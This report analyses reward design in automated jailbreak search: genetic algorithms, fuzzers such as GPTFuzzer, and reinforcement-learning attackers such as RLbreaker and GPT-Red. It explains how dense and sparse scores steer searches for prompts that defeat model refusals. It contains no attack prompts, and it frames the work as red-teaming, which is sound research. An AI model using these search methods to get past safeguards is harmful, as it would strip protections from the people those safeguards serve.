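# Dense and Sparse Rewards in Automated Jailbreak Search

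## What automated jailbreak search is and what its reward does

Automated jailbreak search uses a computer program to find prompts that make a language model answer questions it would normally refuse. The program sends a prompt to the model, converts the response into a number called the reward, and uses that number to decide what to try next. In genetic algorithms, one of the main search methods, the reward is called fitness. Some programs use a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Designers of later attacks have blamed that choice for the poor results of earlier ones, and several prefer a graded reward, such as a measure of how closely the response resembles a stored answer to the same question. Judging their claim requires knowing what the reward does inside the search and how far it can differ from what it is meant to measure.

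### Jailbreaks and the case for automation

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes its aim as output that breaches safety guidelines. "Adversarial attack" is a wider term that covers any input crafted to produce a wrong output, such as the wrong label for a picture. In prompt injection, a related attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page, to pull the model away from its task. Several of the programs described below search for prompt injections, but they search in much the same way.

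Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. Minor jailbreaks unblock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, narrow ones unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, so it wants to find the serious jailbreaks before malicious users do.

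People can search for jailbreaks by hand, but it is slow. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the company and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Manual testing is also hard to reproduce and to repeat for each new model version, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Developers also want successful attacks as training data, in a volume and variety that human testers cannot supply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026).

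Automated attacks used to be lower in quality than human ones. Lin and colleagues found that automated methods often produce less varied attacks than people do, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans routinely outperformed the automated attacks then available. But OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a language model it trained as an attacker, succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. This comparison covers only prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether automated attacks also outperform human ones at jailbreaking.

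### The search loop

Suppose developers have trained a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. A search program tries to overcome the refusals of this model, called the target model. The program starts from a seed, which is a stored prompt. A mutator, an operation such as shortening or rephrasing, turns the seed into a new prompt. The program sends this prompt to the target model and scores the response. It then keeps the new prompt as a seed, drops it, or stops if the response names the culprit. If it has not stopped, it picks a seed and repeats the process.

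Four responses from such a search, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Response of the target model | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one sentence | 0 | 0.1 |
| Refuses, but chats about detective fiction | 0 | 0.2 |
| Describes the last chapter without naming the culprit | 0 | 0.7 |
| Names the culprit | 1 | 1.0 |

Nasr and colleagues treat most adaptive attacks as versions of one such loop. Lin and colleagues divide it into three parts: the space of possible prompts, the operation that moves through that space, and the goal. The reward is part of the goal. Because the parts are separable, a designer can in principle change the reward and leave the rest of the attack alone, which a fair test of rewards requires.

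A search could also ignore feedback by writing many unrelated prompts, sending them all and keeping whichever one worked, a method called best-of-N sampling. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an attacker that received the outcome of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the second attacker succeeded more often, especially when that number was large. Feedback therefore helped in this comparison, but the tool that supplied it can return the target's response, the likelihoods of its words and comments from other models, as well as a number.

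### What each kind of search does with the score

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and replaces it each generation. The program computes a fitness for every prompt, picks the fitter ones as parents, joins pieces of two parents (crossover) and makes random changes (mutation). Fitness affects which prompts become parents but doesn't change how the program mutates them. AutoDAN and Open Sesame are early genetic algorithms for finding jailbreaks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses a more elaborate genetic search to test a defence. One language model proposes changes, another grades each response from 0 to 10, and the program selects which prompts to keep for variety as well as quality.

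Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program feeds altered inputs to a piece of software until something breaks. A jailbreak fuzzer such as GPTFuzzer mutates templates, which are reusable texts with a gap for the test question. It uses the score to decide which templates worked and adds those to its pool of seeds. Fuzzing closely resembles genetic algorithms, and Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *RL-JACK*, classify GPTFuzzer as a genetic method. They criticize all such methods for changing prompts at random, with no strategy for choosing a mutator.

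A reinforcement-learning agent also uses the score to adjust its policy, the learned rule it uses to choose its next action. In RL-JACK and the related attack RLbreaker, the action is choosing how to change the prompt. In GPT-Red, the policy is a language model that writes the attack itself. In both cases, training makes choices more likely if they earned more reward than usual and less likely if they didn't. A misleading score therefore does more damage than in a fuzzer, where it leaves a bad pool of prompts, because it distorts the policy behind every later prompt, including prompts for questions that never came up in training.

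An attacker that is itself a language model has information besides the reward. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI explains that it chose reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent partly because successes were rare and came late. The attacker could also try a candidate attack in a simulator and read a full record of the target's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI considered richer than a single pass/fail signal. This kind of search can work with a poor reward when a fuzzer cannot, and comparisons between the two should account for this.

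### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is sparse when it is zero for nearly every attempt. It is dense when it takes many values and so ranks failed attempts, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

*AlphaCNOT* (2026), a paper on simplifying quantum circuits, gives a harmless example of combining dense and sparse rewards. The program has to turn a grid of zeros and ones into the identity matrix. An untrained program would never finish, so a sparse reward of 1 for the finished matrix and 0 otherwise would always be 0. *AlphaCNOT* therefore starts with a dense reward for each step, based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that still differ from the goal. Once this has trained the program well enough to earn the sparse reward, a second phase trains it on that reward. The combination did better than the dense reward alone.

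A binary reward, which has only two values, is not necessarily sparse. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a pass-or-fail reward on puzzles. The reward worked well enough for mazes, which the model already solved fairly often, but it gave little useful signal on Sokoban and FlowFree, harder puzzles that the model almost never solved at first.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) quantifies the effect for a training method that makes a group of attempts at one task and learns only from differences in reward within the group. If the reward has two values and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts in a group get the same reward with probability *p^G* + (1 − *p*)*^G*, and the policy learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts and *p* at 10%, this probability is 43%,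 nearly all of it from groups in which every attempt fails. With the same two-valued reward and *p* at 50%, it is less than 1%.

A dense reward can have just a few levels. In experiments on agents that work through harmless tasks over many turns, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that a reward with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage that a finely graded reward had over a binary one. Most of the benefit came from giving different scores to attempts that would otherwise have tied at zero.

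### Density is not accuracy

The debate about jailbreak rewards often confuses how many values a score can take with whether high values go with real success. In the detective novel example, a check for refusal phrases is binary, and it is inaccurate because it gives full marks to a response that summarises the wrong book. A reader who knows the novel gives accurate verdicts of 0 or 1, which are sparse if attacks seldom succeed. A similarity measure is dense, but it might give 0.8 to a fluent account of the last chapter that gets the one important detail wrong by naming an innocent character as the murderer.

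Replacing an attack's keyword check with a graded comparison changes both the density and the accuracy of its reward. If the attack then does better, we can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible.

Automatic verdicts can be badly wrong. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic checks had flagged. Those tests looked for behavioural failures in general, so the proportion may not apply to jailbreaks, but the paper notes that genetic and fuzzing tools also typically rely on automated judges or refusal patterns. Attack success rate, the share of test questions on which an attack counts as successful, has the same weakness because it depends on the check used to decide what counts. Lin and colleagues observe that studies differ mainly in this check.

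An inaccurate score is more dangerous in a search, because the program looks for whatever scores well, including attacks that score well only by mistake. Raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues inspected all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a flaw in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues give a reward of 0 to any attack that breaks the rules of the test, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a dense score can also hold back a search on weakly defended models if it aligns poorly with true success.

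Successful jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic proposes to score severity on four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. For most of its running time, however, a search lacks a way to compare failed attempts, and this scale doesn't provide one because it applies only to jailbreaks that already work.

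### The signals in use

A search's access to the target model limits what it can measure. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to the model's parameters and gradients (white-box access), access to output probabilities, and access to the generated text alone. Most of the common signals need only the text.

| Signal | Values | Access to the target model | What else the search needs |
|---|---|---|---|
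| Absence of refusal keywords | Binary | Text | A list of phrases |
| Harm classifier | Binary as a label, graded as a confidence | Text | A trained classifier |
| Judge verdict | Binary | Text | A second language model with instructions |
| Judge rating | Graded, often 0–10 or 1–10 | Text | A second language model with a scale |
| Similarity to a reference answer | Graded | Text | An embedding model and a stored answer for each question |
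| Likelihood of a target phrase | Graded | Output probabilities; gradient methods also need the parameters | A chosen phrase |

The likelihood of a target phrase is the probability the target model assigns to a fixed piece of text, usually an opening that signals agreement. This score can change even while the model still refuses. Lin and colleagues call it a proxy goal, since a response may open agreeably and then fail to answer. To measure similarity to a reference answer, the program converts the response and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and typically takes the cosine of the angle between them. Larger classifiers are generally more accurate but slower, according to Lin and colleagues, which is a practical problem because a search may have to call them thousands of times.

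Designers can convert a graded signal into a binary one with a threshold. *EvoDefense* (2026), which describes a defence, has a model rate each response from 1 (full compliance with the harmful request) to 10 (no compliance) and treats any response that scores below a cut-off as unsafe. Designers can also get a graded signal from a binary one by repeating the attack. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) sends the same attack *m* times and calculates the fraction of attempts that succeed. This requires *m* times as many queries, and an attack that fails every time still scores 0.

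### The disputed word "sparse"

Papers from 2026 differ on whether to call a cosine similarity reward dense or sparse. In reviewing earlier work, Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe RLbreaker's reward as sparse and based on cosine similarity to known harmful responses. But in their own experiments, the dense reward is the average cosine similarity, and the sparse reward is 1 for a similarity above 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

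*A Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Jailbreaking with RL-Based Dynamic Prompting*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ikramullah, Lee and colleagues, gives cosine similarity and pass/fail as examples of "sparse or binary rewards" and uses "dense" for a weighted combination of five judge ratings. It also counts RL-JACK among the attacks that learn from sparse feedback, although Chen and colleagues present RL-JACK's reward as dense. This broad use of "sparse" may arise partly because the paper objects to "sparse or one-dimensional" rewards together, and a single similarity score is one-dimensional. Elsewhere, "sparse" refers to timing, as when OpenAI describes "sparse and delayed" signals that arrive only after a long task.

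In this report, "sparse" means only that the reward is rarely nonzero. A raw cosine similarity is dense, even if it rests on a single criterion and tracks success badly. Applying a threshold of 0.7 to that similarity makes the reward binary, and it is sparse as long as few responses pass the threshold.

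## What a search can learn from pass-or-fail feedback in theory

Suppose that every prompt a search sends has the same probability *p* of success, independent of the others, and that the search receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If *p* is 0.001, the first success takes an average of 1/*p*, or 1,000, queries. Half of searches succeed within 693 queries, but one in twenty still has no success after almost 3,000.

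Until the first success, the program has only a list of failures, and each failure carries very little information. Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if one of them was predictable. A pass-or-fail result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

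bits, which is about 0.011 when *p* is 0.001. A success carries almost 10 bits, but 999 queries in 1,000 return a failure, which carries 0.0014.

| Success probability | Expected wait (queries) | Information per query (bits) | Chance that 20 candidates all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.081 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.98 |

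The last column matters for a genetic algorithm, which has to compare the members of a generation. With 20 candidates and *p* at 0.001, all 20 fail in 98% of generations, and the first success comes on average in about the fiftieth generation.

A graded score can carry more information than a pass-or-fail result. A rating with ten equally common levels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is the most a search could learn from each rating. It can learn far less if the ratings are inaccurate. A random number from 1 to 10 also carries 3.3 bits, for example, but it gives the search no information about how to improve a prompt.

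The calculation also assumes that *p* never changes. In practice, small variations on a successful prompt probably succeed more often than the average prompt, so a program can progress quickly once it has one success. A binary reward therefore slows the search mostly before the first success, and good starting seeds can shorten that period a great deal.

### Ties and random drift

When all 20 candidates score zero, a genetic algorithm still has to pick parents. *Analysing Equilibrium States for Population Diversity* (Lengler, Opris and Sudholt, 2023) points out that on a plateau, where every candidate has the same fitness, any fitness-based selection method amounts to picking uniformly at random if the program breaks ties at random.

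The population still changes, because by luck some prompts leave several descendants and others leave none. *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, a paper on selection methods, calls this genetic drift and counts it among the main causes of lost diversity. *Fitness landscapes and evolution* calculates that, without differences in fitness, a population of *M* members that replaces itself every generation comes to share a single ancestor after about *M* generations. For 20 prompts, that is about 20 generations, or 400 queries. If *p* is 0.001, there is a 67% chance that all 400 fail, in which case the search would have discarded nearly all its starting seeds before it had any evidence about which ones to keep.

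Mutation counters this loss by adding variety. Lengler and colleagues derive the level of diversity at which the two effects balance in an algorithm that replaces one member at a time. For a population of 20 strings of 20 bits, with an average of one flipped bit per mutation, their formula implies that two members differ in 6.9 bits on average, compared with 10 for two random strings. The population thus searches a narrower region than independent guesses would, even though all candidates score the same. Lengler and colleagues suspect that diversity is usually even lower when fitness varies, but the population then narrows around candidates that scored well.

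### A hidden string of 20 bits

In one puzzle, a program has to find a hidden string of 20 zeros and ones, out of 2^20 (1,048,576) possibilities. It uses a simple evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, which keeps one string at a time. At each step the program copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the string's length (here 20), and keeps the copy if it scores at least as high as the original. The puzzle has two versions, which differ only in how they score a string.

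In the harder version, called Needle, the only feedback is whether a string is right or wrong. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a result that the (1+1) EA needs about 1.58 × 2^*n* queries on average when the string length *n* is large. For 20 bits, that is roughly 1.66 million queries, compared with 1.05 million for pure guessing. The algorithm does worse because more than a third of its mutations flip no bits, so it queries the same string again.

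Replacing the evolutionary algorithm with a better method could save about two-thirds of the queries at most, and the number needed would still double with every extra bit. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) reports that the best possible black-box search, which can learn about strings only by querying them, needs 2^(*n*−1) + 0.5 queries on average, or about 524,000 for 20 bits. A program can achieve this average by never trying a string twice. The bound applies to every such search, including reinforcement learning.

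In the easier version, the score is the number of bits that match the hidden string. Researchers call this problem OneMax. For this version, Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give the average number of queries as

*en* ln *n* − 1.893*n* + (*e*/2) ln *n* + 0.598,

apart from an error that shrinks as *n* grows. The formula gives about 130 queries for 20 bits.

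| Feedback | Growth with length *n* | 20 bits | 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 2^*n* | 1.66 million queries | 1.7 trillion queries |
| Number of matching bits | *n* log *n* | 130 queries | 330 queries |

The proof in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) explains the difference by bounding the wait for each improvement. If *s* bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation flips one of them and leaves everything else alone is at least *s*/(*en*), so the expected wait is at most *en*/*s*. The waits from *s* = *n* down to *s* = 1 add up to at most *en*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which grows like *en* ln *n*. For *n* = 20, nearly one query in five fixes a bit without spoiling another when ten bits are wrong. Even with this very helpful score, the last wrong bit takes about 53 queries on average.

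The (1+1) EA uses the match count only to decide which of two strings is better, so it discards some of the information. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) compares the puzzle to the board game Mastermind and notes that the best strategies need on the order of *n*/log *n* queries. The saving from a better strategy is small next to the difference between 130 queries and 1.66 million, which comes entirely from the score.

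Many different prompts may overcome the same refusal, so a jailbreak search seldom faces odds as poor as finding one bit string in a million. Unlike the score for bit strings, a score for prompts also rarely splits into separate parts that a mutator can fix one at a time. The puzzle is therefore no guide to how many queries a real attack will need. It does show that genetic search can use dense fitness well but fails on the plateau.

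### Reinforcement learning on a flat reward

Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward as much as a genetic algorithm does. Its ability to learn which changes to make might solve the problem if random mutation were the main weakness of genetic attacks.

Training methods that compare attempts within a group turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and usually dividing by the standard deviation. If all *K* attempts score zero, every advantage is also zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 99.2% for eight attempts and *p* = 0.001. At that success rate, a group would need 693 attempts for an even chance of containing at least one success. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute failures in training attackers against strongly defended models to this effect.

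Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Chen, Nie and colleagues adapted for RLbreaker in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024), compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. This doesn't solve the problem either, because if every reward is zero, the prediction soon approaches zero too and the advantages disappear.

Delayed feedback adds to the difficulty. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that language models in training usually receive a reward only after they finish a response. Even when a response succeeds, the training method still has to work out which of the earlier choices deserve credit.

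Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested both types of reward on the harmless task of producing one particular line from a film. One reward was pass-or-fail, and the other depended on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. With the pass-or-fail reward, a model that already produced the line 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, while another that had never produced it in 10,000 samples stayed at zero. A third model started at about 0.5% and reached 10% with the pass-or-fail reward but almost 50% with edit distance.

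The gap was even larger for a mathematics problem in the same paper. A model that initially solved it 4% of the time reached 10% with a pass-or-fail reward and 92% with partial credit for intermediate steps. These results come from one film quotation and one mathematics problem, and the researchers could design an unusually accurate graded reward for each, so they show how much a dense reward can help under good conditions.

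The experiments also showed two limits of partial credit. When Clay and colleagues first trained a model on the film line, rewarding it by edit distance led to fewer exact quotations than pass-or-fail feedback, probably because edit distance gave so much credit for near misses. After they trained one model to avoid the correct answer to the mathematics problem, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

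### The same plateau in software testing

Software testers faced this difficulty long before anyone searched for jailbreaks. Suppose a program has a branch, or section of code, that runs only if the input *x* equals 7,301, and a tester wants to find an input that reaches it. If the only feedback is whether the program entered the branch, the search is a Needle problem. Testers therefore use branch distance, which measures how far the condition is from being true, in this case |*x* − 7,301|. The distance is 301 for an input of 7,000 and 1 for an input of 7,300, so the search can move toward inputs with smaller distances.

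The method fails if the programmer stores the result of the comparison in a true-or-false variable, known as a flag, and tests the flag later. Every wrong input then makes the flag false, so all wrong inputs have the same distance. Testers can solve this "flag problem" by rewriting a temporary copy of the program so that the branch tests the original comparison again. They run the search on the copy and then use the resulting input on the original.

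A check for refusals acts like a flag because it reduces every response to true or false. Software testers can fix a flag by restoring the comparison behind it, but they need the source code to do so. Someone who sees only the target model's text can't do this for a refusal and has to use similarity to a reference answer instead of branch distance. That similarity isn't guaranteed to rise as a prompt gets closer to working.

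Fuzzers for ordinary software have another remedy, coverage feedback. Crashes are rare, so a fuzzer such as AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code as a seed, even if nothing crashed. For example, a program might continue only if a file begins with a certain four-byte sequence. If it compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, and the fuzzer may have to try about 4.3 billion possibilities. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time and each correct byte leads to new code, a fuzzer that tries the values systematically needs at most 4 × 256, or 1,024, attempts.

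Coverage measures novelty rather than closeness to a crash, so a fuzzer can collect many new inputs that never lead to one. Still, coverage lets the fuzzer rank some failed inputs above others. A language model's response comes with no record of which code the prompt reached, so a jailbreak fuzzer has to get any partial credit from the score.

### RLbreaker's grid argument

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument against genetic search in an appendix to *When LLM Meets DRL*. They imagine a grid of *n* × *n* cells, one of which is the target. What they call guided search visits the cells one by one and needs *n*² visits in the worst case. Stochastic search, the category in which they place genetic algorithms, guesses at random. Its chance of having found the target after *m* guesses is

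1 − (1 − 1/*n*²)^*m*,

which reaches 95% when *m* is about 3*n*². They conclude that stochastic search needs at least three times as many visits.

The two numbers measure different things. Visiting cells in order takes *n*² visits in the worst case. Random guessing has no worst case, since it can miss forever, so Chen and colleagues use the number of guesses needed for a 95% chance of success. On a 10 × 10 grid with the target equally likely to be in any cell, visiting in order takes 50.5 visits on average and guessing takes 100, about twice as many. A 95% chance of success takes 95 visits in order or 299 guesses. In both comparisons, the whole difference comes from repeated guesses, which a program could avoid by keeping a list of visited cells.

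A more serious flaw is that neither strategy uses feedback. Visiting the cells in order isn't guided search. The accompanying picture shows a search that heads for the target in a fixed direction, for example along a gradient, but a search guided that way could cross the grid from corner to corner in 2(*n* − 1) steps, which is 18 on the 10 × 10 grid, far fewer than 100. Random guessing isn't a genetic algorithm either, because it has no parents, mutation or selection. If the cells had scores that rose towards the target, a genetic algorithm could follow them too. The argument compares two ways of searching a plateau, so it doesn't show whether a dense reward beats a sparse one.

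Chen and colleagues make a stronger complaint about random mutators, adding that genetic attacks lack informative feedback on which mutators work. A rough calculation shows how much random choice might slow a search. RLbreaker chooses among five mutators. Suppose success requires a particular sequence of five mutations. If the score rises after each correct mutation, random choice needs an average of five tries per mutation, or 25 in total, while a perfect policy needs five in total. If the score rises only at the end, random choice has a 1 in 3,125 chance of producing the right sequence on each attempt, and an untrained policy has about the same chance until it earns its first reward.

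Unlike random mutation, a reinforcement learning policy can apply what it learned from past rewards to new questions. This advantage depends on a reward that the policy can already obtain before training. A fair comparison would therefore score both methods the same way, once with sparse rewards and once with dense ones.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add rewards for progress, a practice known as shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when these added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In one of its cautionary examples, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

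Their solution begins with a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as its estimated closeness to the goal. When the program moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The program gains when it approaches the goal and has to pay the gain back when it retreats. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If every ending has a potential of zero, all episodes from the same starting state get the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

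The invented scores for the detective novel show what can go wrong. Suppose an episode starts from a response that scores 0.1 and ends when the target model names the culprit or after five queries. Rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1.

| Episode | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded score paid at every step | Pass-or-fail reward plus potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the last chapter (0.7), then names the culprit (1.0) | 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
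| Describes the last chapter five times (0.7 each time) | 0 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

If the program receives the graded score at every step, it earns twice as much by never succeeding as it does by succeeding. The potential adds −0.1 to both episodes, so the successful one still earns one point more.

RLbreaker uses the kind of reward in the middle column. It gives the agent the raw similarity as a reward at every step and stops when the similarity passes a threshold, so the agent could in principle collect more reward by staying just below the threshold than by crossing it. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because the agent only chooses mutators and may not control the responses precisely enough, and heavy discounting would weaken the incentive.

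The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee faster learning. A potential helps only if it tends to rise as the search gets closer to success. The theorem is also of little use for a genetic algorithm that ranks individual prompts instead of adding up rewards over time. Such an algorithm can't collect extra reward by lingering at partial progress, but it will favor the wrong prompts if they score highest.

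### Scores that lead to a false peak

A misleading graded score can be much worse than a flat one. Suppose that in the 20-bit puzzle the hidden string still gets the highest score, but every other string gets one point for each *wrong* bit. The (1+1) EA moves steadily away from the hidden string and almost always ends up with all 20 bits wrong. From there, flipping fewer than 20 bits lowers the score, so the program can reach the hidden string only by flipping all 20 at once, which has a probability of 1 in 20^20 per query.

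Researchers call this score a trap function. Doerr cites it as a case where the expected number of queries is on the order of *n*^*n*, or about 10^26 for 20 bits. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* that trying every string takes only 2^*n* queries, or about a million. Even the (1+1) EA would need just 1.66 million queries if it received "right or wrong" instead of the misleading score.

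Few real scores are this misleading, and a search can escape from smaller traps. Wang and colleagues study a puzzle called DeceivingLeadingBlocks, in which the program must solve pairs of bits from left to right. For the current pair, two wrong bits score higher than one wrong bit. Simple algorithms that never accept a lower score need on the order of *n*³ queries. The Metropolis algorithm, which accepts a worse string with a probability that depends on how much worse it is, needs on the order of *n*². A jailbreak search might likewise benefit from keeping some lower-scoring prompts. This works for shallow traps, but it would do little against one that takes 20 simultaneous changes to escape.

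A similarity score for the detective novel would be deceptive if it gave 0.7 to a long, evasive discussion of the last chapter and 0.4 to a blunt answer that named the culprit. A genetic algorithm using only this score would favour prompts that produced long evasions and could discard a prompt that worked. A designer can reduce this danger by using the graded score to rank failed attempts and a separate, more accurate check to recognise successes. The check would catch any success the search found, but the graded score could still steer the search away from successes.

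### What a run of failures shows

People also use failed searches as evidence that a model is safe. If *N* independent tries each have success probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/*N*, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can rule out a success probability above about 0.003 with 95% confidence.

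This reading assumes that the tries are independent, but a search makes new prompts from old ones. Suppose that 5% of seeds are promising, that one in ten variations on a promising seed succeeds, and that variations on other seeds never do. The overall success probability is then 0.005. If a tester draws a new seed for each of 1,000 prompts, the chance that they all fail is 0.7%. If the tester instead makes 100 variations on each of ten seeds, that chance is 60%, because there is a 60% chance that none of the ten seeds is promising. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.003, which is below the true probability.

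The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, whereas a good search raises it. In the match-count puzzle, the first guess has less than one chance in a million of being right, but once only one bit is still wrong, each query has about one chance in 53. Early failures therefore reflect the success rate of the queries already sent and don't limit that of later ones.

A tester can restore the bound by counting each complete search as one try. If 20 independent searches with freshly drawn seeds all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of such searches would succeed. The bound applies only to searches with the same program, reward and number of queries. Pass-or-fail searches could get stuck on a plateau and fail all 20 times against a model that the same program would jailbreak if its reward were a more informative score.

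## What feedback genetic and fuzzing attacks use

If a genetic attack scores prompts only as pass or fail, all failed prompts get the same score, which can explain why the attack is weak. This explanation doesn't apply to AutoDAN and Open Sesame, two early attacks from 2023, because they don't use pass-or-fail scores. GPTFuzzer, also from 2023, starts from pass-or-fail verdicts but combines them into a graded score when it tests a prompt on many questions at once.

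In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues describe the genetic attacks AutoDAN and Open Sesame as comparing the response with a desired pattern. They raise the problem of sparse rewards when discussing a simple reinforcement-learning design that earns 1 whenever the response contains no refusal phrase. They mainly criticize genetic attacks for choosing mutators at random, and they repeat this criticism in the RLbreaker paper.

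### GPTFuzzer on a single question

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorts responses into four classes to decide which count as successes. A full refusal rejects the request, while a partial refusal follows the prompt's scenario but withholds the forbidden content. Partial compliance supplies the content with a warning, and full compliance supplies it without one. Both kinds of compliance score 1 and both kinds of refusal score 0. This scoring discards a distinction that might have helped the search, since a partial refusal is arguably closer to success than a full one.

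The verdicts are fairly accurate. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 responses by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. It matched the human labels 96% of the time on questions kept out of training. A check for refusal phrases matched them 71% of the time and detected only about a third of the successful jailbreaks.

Whether this binary reward is also sparse depends on the target model. When Yu and colleagues tried 77 human-written templates on 100 questions, about 74% of attempts succeeded against Vicuna-7B and 29% against ChatGPT, but only 1.2% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

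GPTFuzzer chooses its next seed with a formula that balances success against novelty. In the simplest version, each seed gets the score

*r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is its average reward so far, *n* the number of times the program has chosen it, *N* the total number of rounds and *c* a constant. The first term favours seeds that have worked and the second favours seeds that the program has seldom tried. GPTFuzzer's own method, MCTS-Explore, applies nearly the same formula to a family tree of templates, in which each new template hangs below the one it came from.

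When GPTFuzzer attacks a single question, its seed-selection formula has no positive rewards to guide it. The program discards failed templates and stops at the first success, so until the search ends, every average reward is zero and the pool contains only the original seeds. The formula therefore always picks the least-used seed, which means it cycles through the list. Every prompt is one mutation away from a human-written template. A search that reaches the 500-query limit tries each of the 77 seeds six or seven times.

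Search with sparse feedback can work if a single mutation often produces a successful jailbreak. Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer against Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 46 questions for which every human-written template had failed. It succeeded on 43 of them when it started from all 77 templates, but on only 21 when it started from the 47 templates that had never worked on any question. Good seeds therefore made up for the missing feedback.

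### Pooling verdicts over many questions

In its other mode, GPTFuzzer inserts each new template into 100 questions and averages the 100 verdicts. A template that works on three questions scores 0.03 and one that works on only one question scores 0.01, so the program can rank them even though each verdict is binary. Templates that fail on every question all score 0, but any template that succeeds at least once joins the pool and can be used to generate new ones.

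In practice, the ranking is coarser than the success counts alone would make it. Before recording a positive reward, MCTS-Explore subtracts a penalty that grows with lineage length, then raises the result to a fixed minimum if it is lower. If that minimum were 0.05, the templates with one and three successes would both count as 0.05, and only larger differences would affect the choice of seed.

Even so, the score carried useful information. Yu and colleagues swapped the selection method while keeping the rest of the program the same, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target:

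| How the program picks a seed from the pool | Success rate of the best template | Success rate of the best five together |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 55% |
| In rotation | 29% | 59% |
| By the formula above | 55% | 81% |
| By MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

Random choice and rotation don't use the score once a template is in the pool, but the two better methods do. A genetic attack can therefore learn from pass-or-fail verdicts if it combines them.

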